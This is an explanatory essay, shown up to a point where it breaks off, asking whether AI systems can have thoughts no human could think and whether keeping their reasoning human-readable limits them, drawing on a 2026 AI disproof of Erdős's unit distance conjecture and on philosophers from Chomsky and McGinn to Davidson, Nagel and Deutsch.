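# Can AI think thoughts that humans cannot, and does keeping its reasoning human-readable limit it?

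## What would it mean for AI thought to be limited to human thought?

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind most current chatbots, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. They now also produce results that no person had found, most visibly in mathematics, which raises the question of whether they can have thoughts that no human could have. Developers often want a model to reason in a form that people can read, but this requirement might limit the model.

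A result from May 2026 illustrates the puzzle. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a suitably rescaled grid gives a count that grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the count stays below n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this by finding arrangements that reach n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for a fixed δ above zero and for infinitely many n. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

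A machine had found something that specialists had missed for nearly eighty years. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) condenses the proof to a few pages and adds the mathematicians' reflections, which lean clearly towards the view that a person could have found it. Erdős's grid amounts to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept that number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the new proof fixes the primes and uses an endless series of ever larger number systems. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, calls it a very "human" proof, though extremely ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same nine people had been set to look for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one in about the time they spent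 studying the model's.

Nobody had applied them to it, since most experts believed the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample. He thought of using number systems of increasing degree, but found them "a very scary dynamic" and got nowhere. Will Sawin gives a technical reason why others would have given up: replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed number system only gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing in that approach suggests trying a sequence of systems. These judgements were made after the fact, and Tsimerman himself warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

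### What counts as a machine's thought

W. T. Gowers, another of the nine, read the model's written reasoning and saw no obvious sign that it searches for ideas less efficiently than people do, but he allowed that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each written step. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To pick the next token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each layer of a neural network. Current models usually write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. We can therefore look for a machine's thoughts in its chain of thought or in its activations. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, already granted that activations "can be considered thinking".

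We can cover both by defining a machine's thought as an internal state or step that carries content and contributes to an answer. For activations, *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) says that an internal structure represents something if its variation systematically tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and if it takes part in the model's computation or output in a reproducible way. Without these conditions, far too many things would count as alien thoughts. A network with N possible internal states allows 2<sup>N</sup> ways of sorting those states into two groups, and nearly all of them are arbitrary, track no regularity and play no part in the computation or output.

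The definition does not require consciousness, because a state can carry content and affect an answer whether or not the machine has conscious experience. Using the word "thought" for both people and machines also fits *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), which places human and machine intelligence in the same category while emphasizing many differences between them.

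Where a system's thoughts come from depends on its training. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people did or wrote, as when a language model is first trained on human text. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, however the system reached them. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with new algorithms for multiplying small matrices (grids of numbers) that beat some of the best human designs. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play helped produce Move 37, a celebrated move by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go.

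Rewarding outcomes only works if something can tell a good outcome from a bad one. In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as the program Lean can do this by verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language. The same essay describes how, in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle together produced a Lean proof that settled another Erdős problem, number 728. A checker can certify such a proof before anyone has understood it. In this case a person, Sothanaphan, later turned the proof into an ordinary readable argument, so humans could understand at least this proof.

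### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "limited to human thought" can express any of these:

1. The confinement claim: every thought an AI can have is human-thinkable. That is, some human could have it, given enough time, teaching, notation and tools.
2. The cost claim: forcing an AI's reasoning to be human-expressible lowers what the AI can achieve. Reasoning is human-expressible if someone can state it in a human language or notation so that a competent reader grasps it.
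3. The necessity claim: superhuman reasoning needs thoughts that are not human-thinkable. Reasoning is superhuman if it reliably reaches correct results that no human or human team has reached or could reach in comparable time.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, only the confinement claim would be true if every AI were a theorem prover that used only textbook steps and could print each one without meaningfully hurting its performance. It would take a billion steps where a mathematician would manage a thousand, so it would outperform every human team, but a person could still think each of its thoughts.

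An electronic nose illustrates the cost claim. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, the device represents a smell by how an array of gas sensors responds together over time, and a network trained on those signals may come to use distinctions for which people have no natural category. Suppose that one of these distinctions is beyond any human, and that the network uses it to tell spoiled food from fresh. If the network then had to reason only in human words for smells, it would become less accurate. In that case, confinement fails and the cost claim holds. But if the textbook prover also exists, the necessity claim is still false, because the prover is a superhuman reasoner that needs no thoughts beyond human reach.

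The necessity claim is that no machine will get past the human level without thoughts humans cannot grasp. It can be true while the other claims are false, but only until a machine passes that level. Suppose the best AI today solves school problems using a distinction humans cannot grasp, and would solve them just as well in plain English. Then confinement is false, and keeping the reasoning readable does not limit what the AI can do. The necessity claim could still be true, because this AI has not passed the human level.

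These claims are no longer independent once a superhuman reasoner exists. If the necessity claim is true, such a machine has thoughts no human can have, so the confinement claim is false. Forcing it to reason readably would also remove what made it superhuman, so readability would limit it. But a single superhuman reasoner that uses only steps humans can think would refute the necessity claim. The unit distance proof is a rather weak candidate for such a case. It is one success, and Wood points out that it doesn't show how often AI systems claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. She also estimates that a human team could have matched it in comparable time.

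An AI could be limited to thoughts that humans can have and still lose time and computing power by writing out each step. So if writing out its reasoning limits an AI's performance, that is not evidence that it can think thoughts that humans cannot.

Human-style reasoning need not make an AI less capable. Hu and Clune trained agents in BabyAI, a simulated maze of rooms where an agent carries out instructions such as fetching a key and putting it next to a ball. One agent learned to imitate a solver's actions and also, at each step, a line of English such as "open red door to explore". It learned faster than an agent that imitated actions alone and finished with a higher success rate, and its lead grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. It also outperformed a control agent with almost the same architecture, which passed raw numbers between its two halves instead of words.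 That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words, because the control wasn't trained to imitate thoughts. The "human" thoughts also came from a hand-coded solver, whose internal states Hu and Clune translated into English by fixed rules. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if readable reasoning always made agents less capable.

### Thinkable by whom?

Whether a thought counts as humanly possible depends a good deal on which human we mean. If we mean a person working without aids, then even a pocket calculator already goes beyond human thought by the standard of working memory. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, notes that human working memory holds about seven items at once, and that simple computers easily exceed this.

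A person with paper and a good teacher can do far more. Wolpert calls such aids "cognitive prostheses", of which language is perhaps the most important. He describes a feedback loop in which extended minds speed up culture and technology, which then extend minds further. He also lists the seven-item limit among the signs that human cognition is severely restricted, but that limit alone shows little about the higher standards, because people can overcome it by writing things down.

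The next possible limit is what a research community can think over generations. The unit distance proof uses number theory that specialists had already developed. Thomas Bloom, in the paper by Alon and colleagues, lists what a single mathematician would have needed to find it: a lot of time, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith that other number systems were worth trying, and enough class field theory (the relevant branch of number theory) to finish the proof. Although that combination is rare, Victor Wang judges that a reader with a semester or two of graduate number theory can follow the short version. Finding a thought is very different from following it, and a thought is human-thinkable if somebody can have it after being taught.

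The most generous standard counts a thought as human if any possible human could think it, given as much time, teaching and equipment as needed. A thought that fails this standard is out of reach in principle. The remark "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think", which Hamming (1980) discusses in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, applies most strongly to such thoughts. A thought that people miss only because they lack time, memory or attention is out of reach in practice. The confinement claim concerns only the most generous standard. Much of the talk about AI outthinking people concerns lower standards, which machines surpassed long ago.

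### Faster, larger and different

A machine's thought can exceed a person's in more than one way, and three cases keep the ways apart.

Multiplying two 30-digit numbers by the school method takes 900 single-digit products and a long addition. A careful person with paper could finish in an afternoon, and a computer in a tiny fraction of a second. A child could check every figure along the way, so the machine's thought differs from the person's only in speed.

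A 10,000-page proof is hard to survey because of its length. A person could understand each page but couldn't hold the whole proof in mind at once. At ten pages a day, reading it would take a thousand days, and the reader would forget the opening long before the end. A community can split the work if enough people care to. Wang remarks that the unit distance argument was easy to check partly because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one. Longer proofs have since appeared. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) mentions a 166-page proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematicians across the world trying to digest 722 papers from OpenAI on 372 open problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of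 Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) goes further and contrasts mathematics as a whole with the "small ribbons" of it that suit human understanding, though a ribbon could be small merely because the rest is too long to read.

In the remaining case, a machine uses a concept (a reusable way of grouping or describing things) that no human has. Other kinds of novelty can be mistaken for this. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* finds that AI and human proofs are more likely to diverge as they grow more complex, but they diverge in which earlier results each new statement builds on, and a reader can trace that. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) distinguishes proofs that depend on a new conceptual idea from those that extend existing methods. People may grasp even a new idea as soon as they hear it.

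Gowers suggests a rough measure of a proof's difficulty, based on the shortest series of hints that experts would need to rebuild it and how surprising each hint is. For the unit distance problem, the hints might start with "look for a counterexample" and go on to number systems of increasing degree. He guesses that the full list is fairly short. A proof that depends on an idea further from what experts know may need a very long list. If a proof depended on a concept that humans could not grasp even in principle, no list of hints would let experts rebuild it, though they might still be able to check it line by line.

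Saying that no human has a concept can mean that no one has learned it yet or that no one could. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an essay on the study of what goes on inside neural networks, notes that a person could learn some of the concepts that only a machine now understands, through effort, good explanation or translation. It calls those that resist every such attempt "alien concepts", and only these would count against the confinement claim. According to the essay, the project of explaining networks to people rests on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to what networks do. Pierucci and colleagues define their target as distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which leaves open whether humans could acquire one.

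## Are there thoughts that humans cannot think?

The confinement claim would be false if a machine had even one thought that no human could have, however much time, teaching and equipment they had. Decades before language models, philosophers were already asking whether there are such thoughts. Many start by comparing people with other animals.

### From a dog's nose to a dog's mind

Hamming argues that there may be thoughts we cannot think, just as there are wavelengths of light we cannot see, flavours we cannot taste, and odours and sounds that dogs can detect but we cannot. Given how our brains are wired, he says, this should not be surprising. He adds that evolution "may possibly" have blocked us from thinking in some directions.

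A limit on the senses usually doesn't limit thought. Humans cannot hear a bat's ultrasonic calls, but a microphone and a screen can display them, and anyone who knows some physics can think about their pitch and timing. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argues that there are truths humans cannot think, but even he grants that we can form concepts of things we cannot perceive, because we can frame hypotheses about them. If thoughts were like smells, this would suggest that we only need better equipment to think the ones now beyond us.

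The comparison with dogs works better with calculus than with smells. A review of Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) in The New York Review of Books distinguishes limits on our senses from limits on our concepts. As we learn how our senses work, we can identify their distortions and correct for them. But we have to state our theories, and even our questions, in concepts we can use, and a more advanced physics might need concepts as far beyond us as calculus is beyond a dog, which no instrument could help to understand it. Unlike the comparison with smells, this one concerns thought, and it shows that one kind of mind can be unable to understand what another kind understands. But dogs have no language, notation or schools, so it doesn't show which limits would remain for a creature that has all of them.

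Limits on our senses may directly limit which experiences we can conceive of. McGinn claims that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red, and that humans cannot conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation. He points out that such concepts need not be complex, so they would be beyond us for a different reason than a 10,000-page proof is. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a hostile review of a later book by McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that McGinn assumes these cases without arguing for them. Even if McGinn is right, his cases cover only concepts of what an experience is like, so a person blind from birth can still learn the optics of red light.

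Hamming also observes that we think well about things of roughly our own size but have great trouble with the very small and the very large. This does seem to be a result of how our minds evolved. But physicists have theories of atoms and galaxies, and students learn them, so thinking about these scales is far from impossible.

### Cognitive closure

Noam Chomsky's *Reflections on Language* (1975) divides the things that puzzle us into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. According to Dennett, Chomsky counts free will as a mystery. Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) calls this kind of limit "epistemic boundedness". Fodor also had a theory of concepts that would explain why such a limit exists. In Dennett's unsympathetic account, Fodor held that nobody ever acquires a new concept by learning a language, because every concept we can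 come to express is innate, so Aristotle had the concept of an airplane but never used it. If each of us is born with a fixed stock of concepts, we could never acquire one outside it. But if people can have concepts they never use, we could not infer the limits of the stock from what people have thought so far.

McGinn calls a type of mind M cognitively closed with respect to a property P, or a theory T, if and only if M's procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P, or an understanding of T. Closure is normally relative to a kind of mind. Armadillos cannot grasp elementary arithmetic and monkeys cannot grasp the property of being an electron, while humans can grasp both. A problem that no possible mind could solve would be absolutely closed, but relative closure would be enough for a machine to have thoughts that humans cannot. Something a mind is closed to can still be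 real, just as the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible ones.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) set out three conditions for claiming that a property is closed to human thought. First, the obstacle must lie in the thinker. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would share it, however clever. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out truths we miss for lack of time, interest or resources. Third, it must be complete, so that no true theory of the property is available to us.

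McGinn gives a reason to think that some things may be closed to humans. He imagines a mind built as the philosopher David Hume believed ours to be, in which every idea copies something the senses have presented. This mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain the things we explain with atoms. Human minds are not like that, but they must work on some principles, and McGinn says it is a substantial claim that those principles happen to allow us to solve every problem we can formulate. That seems right, so anyone who thinks human understanding has no limits bears some burden of proof, though the argument doesn't show where the limits are.

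McGinn thinks he can locate one of them. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how brains give rise to conscious experience. He sees two routes by which we might form the concept of P:

- We could look inward. But introspection shows us our experiences and never how they depend on the brain.
- We could study the brain. But the senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make it clear why there is any experience there.

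He also thinks we cannot infer P from what we observe in the brain. In his view, explanations of physical data lead only to more physical properties, just as we form the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of the objects we see. He concludes that we cannot grasp P, and that our descendants couldn't either, however large their frontal lobes grew, if they still formed their concepts in the same ways.

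The last remark matters for the comparison with machines because it makes closure depend on how a mind forms concepts, so extra speed or memory would not remove it. But McGinn concedes that our mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection, and he uses them to imagine a mind that could solve the problem by thinking about brains the way we think about numbers. If humans already have another way of forming concepts, he still needs to explain why it could never lead us to P.

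### The narrowness of human mathematics

McGinn argues from one hard problem, whereas Wolpert tries to show that our science and mathematics as a whole are narrow. Brains use more energy per unit of mass than almost any other organ, so we should expect natural selection to have left us with little more ability than our ancestors needed on the savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that was neither useful there nor a by-product of one that was, then we lack it.

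The argument's weakness is its exception for by-products. Particle physics was useless on the savanna too, and Wolpert himself asks why we are capable of it and considers whether the ability is a by-product of some other trait. But if a by-product can be that rich, we can't use the resources brains require to infer what else we might be capable of.

Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. We know that every other species that has ever lived lacked the abilities needed to grasp physical reality in full, because our science contains things that none of them could understand. Humans are the only species for which we do not know the answer. Wolpert applies Laplace's rule that after n failures in n trials, the probability that the next trial will also fail is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion other species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert calls the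 argument "admittedly crude", and this kind of reasoning can go wrong. Before humans appeared, the same calculation would have given the same tiny chance that the next species would build any science.

Wolpert's most original argument is that our mathematics may be limited by its form, which it shares with human language. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" has five symbols), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form, and people developed it to talk to one another. Some writers think we are lucky that it can also express the laws of nature. Wolpert compares this to an ant congratulating itself because it can express all the laws it knows in scent trails. There may be mathematics whose proofs are continuous or many-dimensional objects that nobody could write as a string.

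Wolpert argues that the limit holds even when mathematicians study infinitely long formulas, because their papers are still finite strings, which refer to infinite structures without containing them. This is fair, but it also makes the limit less damaging, because people have used finite strings to prove a great deal about infinite structures. The limit would also apply to digital computers, which work on finite strings too. That is one reason to ask separately whether the theory of computation implies that humans could think every thought a machine can.

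### Could we recognise a thought we cannot translate?

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the idea of a thought humans cannot think makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) doubts that it does, at least in its extreme form. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories for organizing experience. Davidson identifies each scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so two schemes differ only where translation fails.

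Suppose we met creatures whose noises we could not translate at all. Davidson believes that any evidence that the noises cannot be interpreted is equally evidence that they are not speech. He refuses to assume this, since that would amount to defining a language as something we can translate. He begins his argument with how we credit people with beliefs. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must present himself as believing it, and must intend to do so. We can hardly attribute such precise beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can translate his words. Davidson admits that until we can say more about the connection between attributing beliefs and intentions and translating words, the case against untranslatable languages "remains obscure".

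He also rejects one way around the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian is too remote from English for us to translate. We would then seem to know of a language whose concepts are alien to us. But we would know that the Saturnian is translating Plutonian only because he tells us so in Saturnian, and his claim should make us wonder whether we have understood his Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would arise if one AI told us that another was having a thought no human could follow.

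Davidson also attacks the picture behind the idea, in which different schemes organize a single uninterpreted content that is neutral between them. He argues that neither this content nor the notion of a theory "fitting the evidence" is intelligible in the way the picture requires. He concludes, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, that we could never be entitled to decide that other people think in concepts, or hold beliefs, utterly unlike ours.

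In his book, Nagel treats this way of thinking as a form of idealism, the view that what exists depends on minds. The essay *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* sets out the thesis he seems to have in mind: necessarily, if something exists, there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. Counting as one of us means having mental capacities not significantly above or below Nagel's own. Edward asks whether this thesis is really idealism, but it could be false whether or not it is.

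To show that it is false, Nagel considers people who keep the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives. We can conceive of things that they cannot, and he imagines others whose faculties exceed ours by a similar amount. He then supposes that the permanent nine-year-olds are the only people. One of them wonders whether the world contains things that none of them could ever understand. Another replies with Davidson's argument that they could never have grounds for calling anything a thought beyond them. We know that the first speaker's guess is correct, because general relativity describes such things. The second may be right about the grounds, but that doesn't make the guess false.

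Nagel's argument is stronger on the question of what exists. Davidson's argument concerns what we could recognise or judge, and a thought can exist without anyone being able to recognise it. His argument also applies most clearly to a language that we cannot translate at all, whereas the confinement claim would fail if we understood a machine perfectly well except for one concept. The test that Pierucci and colleagues propose can also give us evidence that a neural network's internal state carries content before anyone has translated it.

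But Nagel stipulates that these people can never understand relativity. It is unclear what would stop a permanent nine-year-old from learning it, given centuries to study, patient teachers and good diagrams. If the only obstacle is a short memory or attention span, then relativity is out of their reach in practice but perhaps not in principle. The story shows that there could be creatures who can never understand some ideas, but it gives us no reason to think that we are such creatures.

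### Why the monkey isn't baffled

Dennett doesn't dispute that some things may lie forever beyond human understanding, but he objects to McGinn's argument from monkeys to humans. A monkey cannot understand physicists' answers about electrons, but it cannot understand the questions either, so it isn't baffled. Humans are baffled by consciousness, and McGinn's own book states the questions clearly. Dennett says that to make his case, McGinn needs a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand its answer.

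McGinn's earlier paper offers a partial reply. The mind built on Hume's principles could notice that the physical world needs explaining, but it would remain permanently perplexed because every correct explanation would mention things it cannot conceive. McGinn adds that children may often be in a similar position for a time. This shows that understanding a question doesn't guarantee the ability to understand its answer. It doesn't meet Dennett's demand, though, because the Humean mind is imaginary and the children eventually become able to understand.

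Another of Dennett's arguments is aimed at Chomsky and Fodor, who have both celebrated the human ability to parse an unlimited number of sentences. He argues that if we can understand all the sentences of our language, we should be able to understand the ones that state the solutions to free will and consciousness. But we can parse a sentence without knowing what one of its words means, and the solution may need a word that no language has yet, just as English in 1700 had no word for electrons. The two sides disagree about whether people could learn that word.

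If creatures are typically unaware of the questions beyond them, as the monkey is, we should not expect our own limits to show up as famous unsolved problems. Wolpert's extreme example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of any question. He asks whether there are tools of thought as basic as the question itself that we are equally unable to imagine. Dennett's objection is therefore strong against McGinn's chosen example, but it gives little reason to doubt that some thoughts are beyond humans, a possibility Dennett accepts anyway.

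### Having a theory without feeling at home in it

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". Vlerick and Boudry distinguish representational closure, where people can never produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, where they can never grasp that theory intuitively. A theory can be easy to grasp and still be false, like Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition of two places at once. Perhaps no human will ever find that natural, but physicists can use the theory's equations to describe accurately what particles do. If the theory is true, people can correctly describe a part of nature that they may never grasp intuitively.

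Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of sliding from one kind of closure to the other. He describes how strange the link between brain and mind seems to us, and concludes that we can never have the theory that explains it. The charge fits some passages well, such as the one where he invites readers to imagine any visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail. But it doesn't fit all of his argument. He also considers what would happen if God gave us P, and he thinks we would then see how it solves the problem. On that account, we are stopped mainly by our inability to form the concept, rather than by a lack of intuition.

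Under this distinction, a theory that people can state, test and use is human-thinkable even if it never feels natural, so strangeness alone doesn't count against the confinement claim. But representational understanding, as Vlerick and Boudry describe it, requires a coherent network of accurate representations. A student who copies Schrödinger's equation without knowing what any of the symbols mean doesn't have the thought it expresses. It is hard to say whether a machine-made theory would count as human-thinkable if people could calculate with it but not connect it to anything else they know.

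### What notation adds

The limits of human thought also depend on the tools people have. Dennett supposes that the brains we are born with cannot manage long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper or a blackboard. So it is uncontroversial that unaided brains have limits, but we can infer little from this about people who have tools. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, a paper on extended and assisted minds, Vlerick (2014) likewise denies that our biology settles whether there are thoughts humans cannot think.

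The growth of the number system, which Hamming describes, is a good test case. People first used numbers to count, and then the need to measure lengths led them to fractions. To accept fractions as numbers, they had to give up the idea that every number has a next one. Zero and the negative numbers came later, and zero brought its own exception, since we cannot divide by it. Zero also changed what people could do on paper. A sign for an empty column distinguishes 307 from 37 and lets a child multiply large numbers column by column, which is very awkward with Roman numerals.

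Square roots of negative numbers were harder to accept. In the sixteenth century, Girolamo Cardano multiplied 5 + √−15 by 5 − √−15 and got 25 − (−15), which is 40. The two numbers also add up to 10. No two ordinary numbers have that sum and product, because ordinary numbers that add up to 10 have a product of at most 25. Cardano told his readers to put aside the "mental tortures" and carry out the operations. He had no picture of what such a number might be, but the notation let him work with it anyway. Mathematicians later found uses for these numbers throughout their subject, including the Gaussian integers behind Erdős's grid. This time they had to give up the usual ordering of numbers from smaller to larger.

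Calculus did something similar for areas and rates of change. Archimedes, one of the best mathematicians in history, found the area of a segment of a parabola with a geometric argument specific to that curve. A school student who knows the notation can now find the area under y = x² with a rule that turns x² into x³/3, and the same rule works for x<sup>10</sup>.

These cases show that humans have repeatedly expanded what they can express, often by using symbols before they understood them. It is therefore risky to assume that what humans cannot express now will always be beyond them. People may be able to coin words for concepts they find inside machines in much the same way.

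However, the history of mathematics is a biased record, because it includes only the extensions of thought that people managed to make and omits any concept that has always defeated us. Wolpert thinks that tools and culture have enlarged our original abilities, but that it is unclear whether they have given us any wholly new ones. On his view, complex numbers and calculus could count as enlargements of our original abilities, because they are still finite strings of symbols. But if everything people can write down counts that way, no example from history could count against him, and his doubt amounts to saying that there may be things nobody can write down.

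### Why nobody can give an example

Thomas Hofweber argues in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017) that even this possibility is an illusion, because there are no facts that humans could not state in any language. In his view, general talk about facts is shorthand for generalizing over what our own language can say. "There is a fact that nobody has noticed" sums up a vast list of possibilities, each of which we could put as a sentence. If the word "fact" works that way, then "there is a fact that no human could state" is false. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds make this hard to accept, because one of them could use the same reasoning to conclude that no fact is beyond people like him, and we know facts that are. Whether Hofweber is right depends on a disputed theory of what we mean when we talk about facts in general, and a theory about our words seems a weak basis for a conclusion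 about what the world contains.

Apart from Hofweber's theory, nothing in these arguments rules out thoughts that humans cannot have, and since every other animal's thinking has limits, it is reasonable to take the possibility seriously. None of the arguments includes an example of such a thought, because giving one would require stating it, and anyone who understood the statement would be having the thought.

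We can still refer to a thought we don't have. A small child can talk about "the theory Einstein published in 1915" without grasping any of it, and McGinn does the same when he writes of the property that explains consciousness. But such a description doesn't show that we could never understand the thing described. It may be that nobody has worked it out yet, and McGinn himself calls the long failure to solve his problem "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

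Wolpert concludes that we cannot currently tell whether there are thoughts humans cannot think, because we can neither rule out something beyond our conception nor conceive of it to confirm that it exists. He hopes that more capable minds, including future AI systems, might tell us. Davidson's puzzle about the Saturnian would then become practical, since we would have to decide whether to believe them. If a machine kept making correct predictions that no human theory could match, and every attempt to explain its method to people failed, we would have evidence that it was using something we had not grasped. To show that no human could ever grasp it, we would also need to rule out that a better teacher or a new notation could make it understandable.

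## If any computation can be done by hand, is any machine thought open to humans?

The theory of computation seems to offer a way to settle the confinement claim without finding an example of an unthinkable thought. The argument is short:

1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
2. An AI's thinking is computation.
3. So nothing an AI thinks is closed to people.

The first premise goes back to Alan Turing, who in the 1930s described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce what any other such machine does, given a description of it. A universal machine's rules can fit on a postcard, so a patient person could follow them.

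The second premise is easy to accept for today's language models, which produce each token by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. If a model picks its next token partly at random, a person could roll dice to make that choice. The physicist David Deutsch thinks the premise would hold for any other machine too. In an essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he claims to have proved in the 1980s that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could imitate any physical object, which would include brains.

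The science fiction writer Greg Egan, a former programmer, gave a popular version of the argument to the philosopher Russell Blackford in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan's 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspects something similar is true of minds. Other beings might think faster or have more facts available, but they would use the same general-purpose tools that humans have. He believes we could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

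Deutsch defends a stronger view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning roughly that they can learn to explain anything that has an explanation, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that there can be no other type of person. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee (a remark also discussed in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*). Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no such aid could supply, then part of the world makes sense only to superhumans, and he thinks that believing this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

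That last charge seems unfair. A chimpanzee doesn't understand quantum theory because of how its brain works, and a human limit could have an equally natural cause. But Deutsch's question is a good one, because it isn't obvious what a mind could lack besides speed and memory.

### One token by hand

Suppose that a language model performs 10<sup>11</sup> operations (a hundred billion) to produce one token, which may be a single short word. A person who does one operation a second, and never sleeps or makes a mistake, would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 3,170 years, to produce the same token. An answer of 300 tokens would take about 950,000 years.

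If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would produce a token every 12.5 seconds and the whole answer in about an hour, and none of them would need to know what the answer was about.

The confinement claim allows people as much time as they need, so slowness alone can't refute it. One contributor to *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, still finds it disingenuous to call something comprehensible "in principle" if comprehending it would take 10<sup>100</sup> times the lifetime of the universe. That is a fair complaint if we want to know what people will actually understand.

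### Executing and understanding

A more serious problem is that the argument's premises are about carrying out computations, while its conclusion is about having thoughts. To connect them, the argument needs the further premise that anyone who can carry out the computation behind a thought can have that thought.

A thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle makes this premise doubtful. As Degrees of Clarity's *Computational Complexity in the Chinese Room* describes it, we would sit in a sealed room while someone outside sent in squiggles that meant nothing to us. We would look them up in a rulebook and send other squiggles back. The squiggles are Chinese, and the rules are so good that people outside would believe they were corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but we wouldn't understand a word.

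Searle wanted to show that a digital computer doesn't think merely by running a program. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if the system does understand and think in Chinese, the person following the rules hasn't had its thoughts.

The extra premise also has a false consequence. A nine-year-old can certainly follow rules that fit on a postcard. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion has little doubt that someone could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, given infinite time and paper, though perhaps nobody could. If carrying out a computation were enough for having the thought, the child's skill alone would give the child access to general relativity and every other theory, but nobody learns relativity by copying symbols from one square to the next.

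Deutsch's comparison with pencil and paper hides this difference. A reply in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another forum discussion, argues that Einstein used a pencil to help his memory and catch his errors, but the important points went back into his brain, where he could reason further with them. Someone who simulated a mind by hand might get only its output.

Deutsch distinguishes copying from understanding. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he notes that apes learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding what they are for. So his claim that people are universal explainers needs more support than the fact that they can follow any set of rules. A participant in the forum discussion of Deutsch doubts that we know this claim is true, because if there were a thought humans couldn't have, no human could offer it as a counterexample.

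Egan's argument has the same gap, because he only suspects that what holds for computers also holds for understanding. In the full interview, he adds that plenty of card games have more complex rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics behind general relativity. That is a good reason not to assume that unfamiliar ideas are impossible to understand. But someone can know the rules of a game without understanding why a strong player chose a particular move.

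### Does every truth have a short explanation?

A defender of Deutsch can reply that people can understand what a machine found without repeating its computation, because explanations, unlike raw computations, can be compressed and taught. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes 999,999 additions. But we can instead pair 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999, and so on. This gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. A child who sees the pairing knows why the answer is right and can explain it to a friend in a minute.

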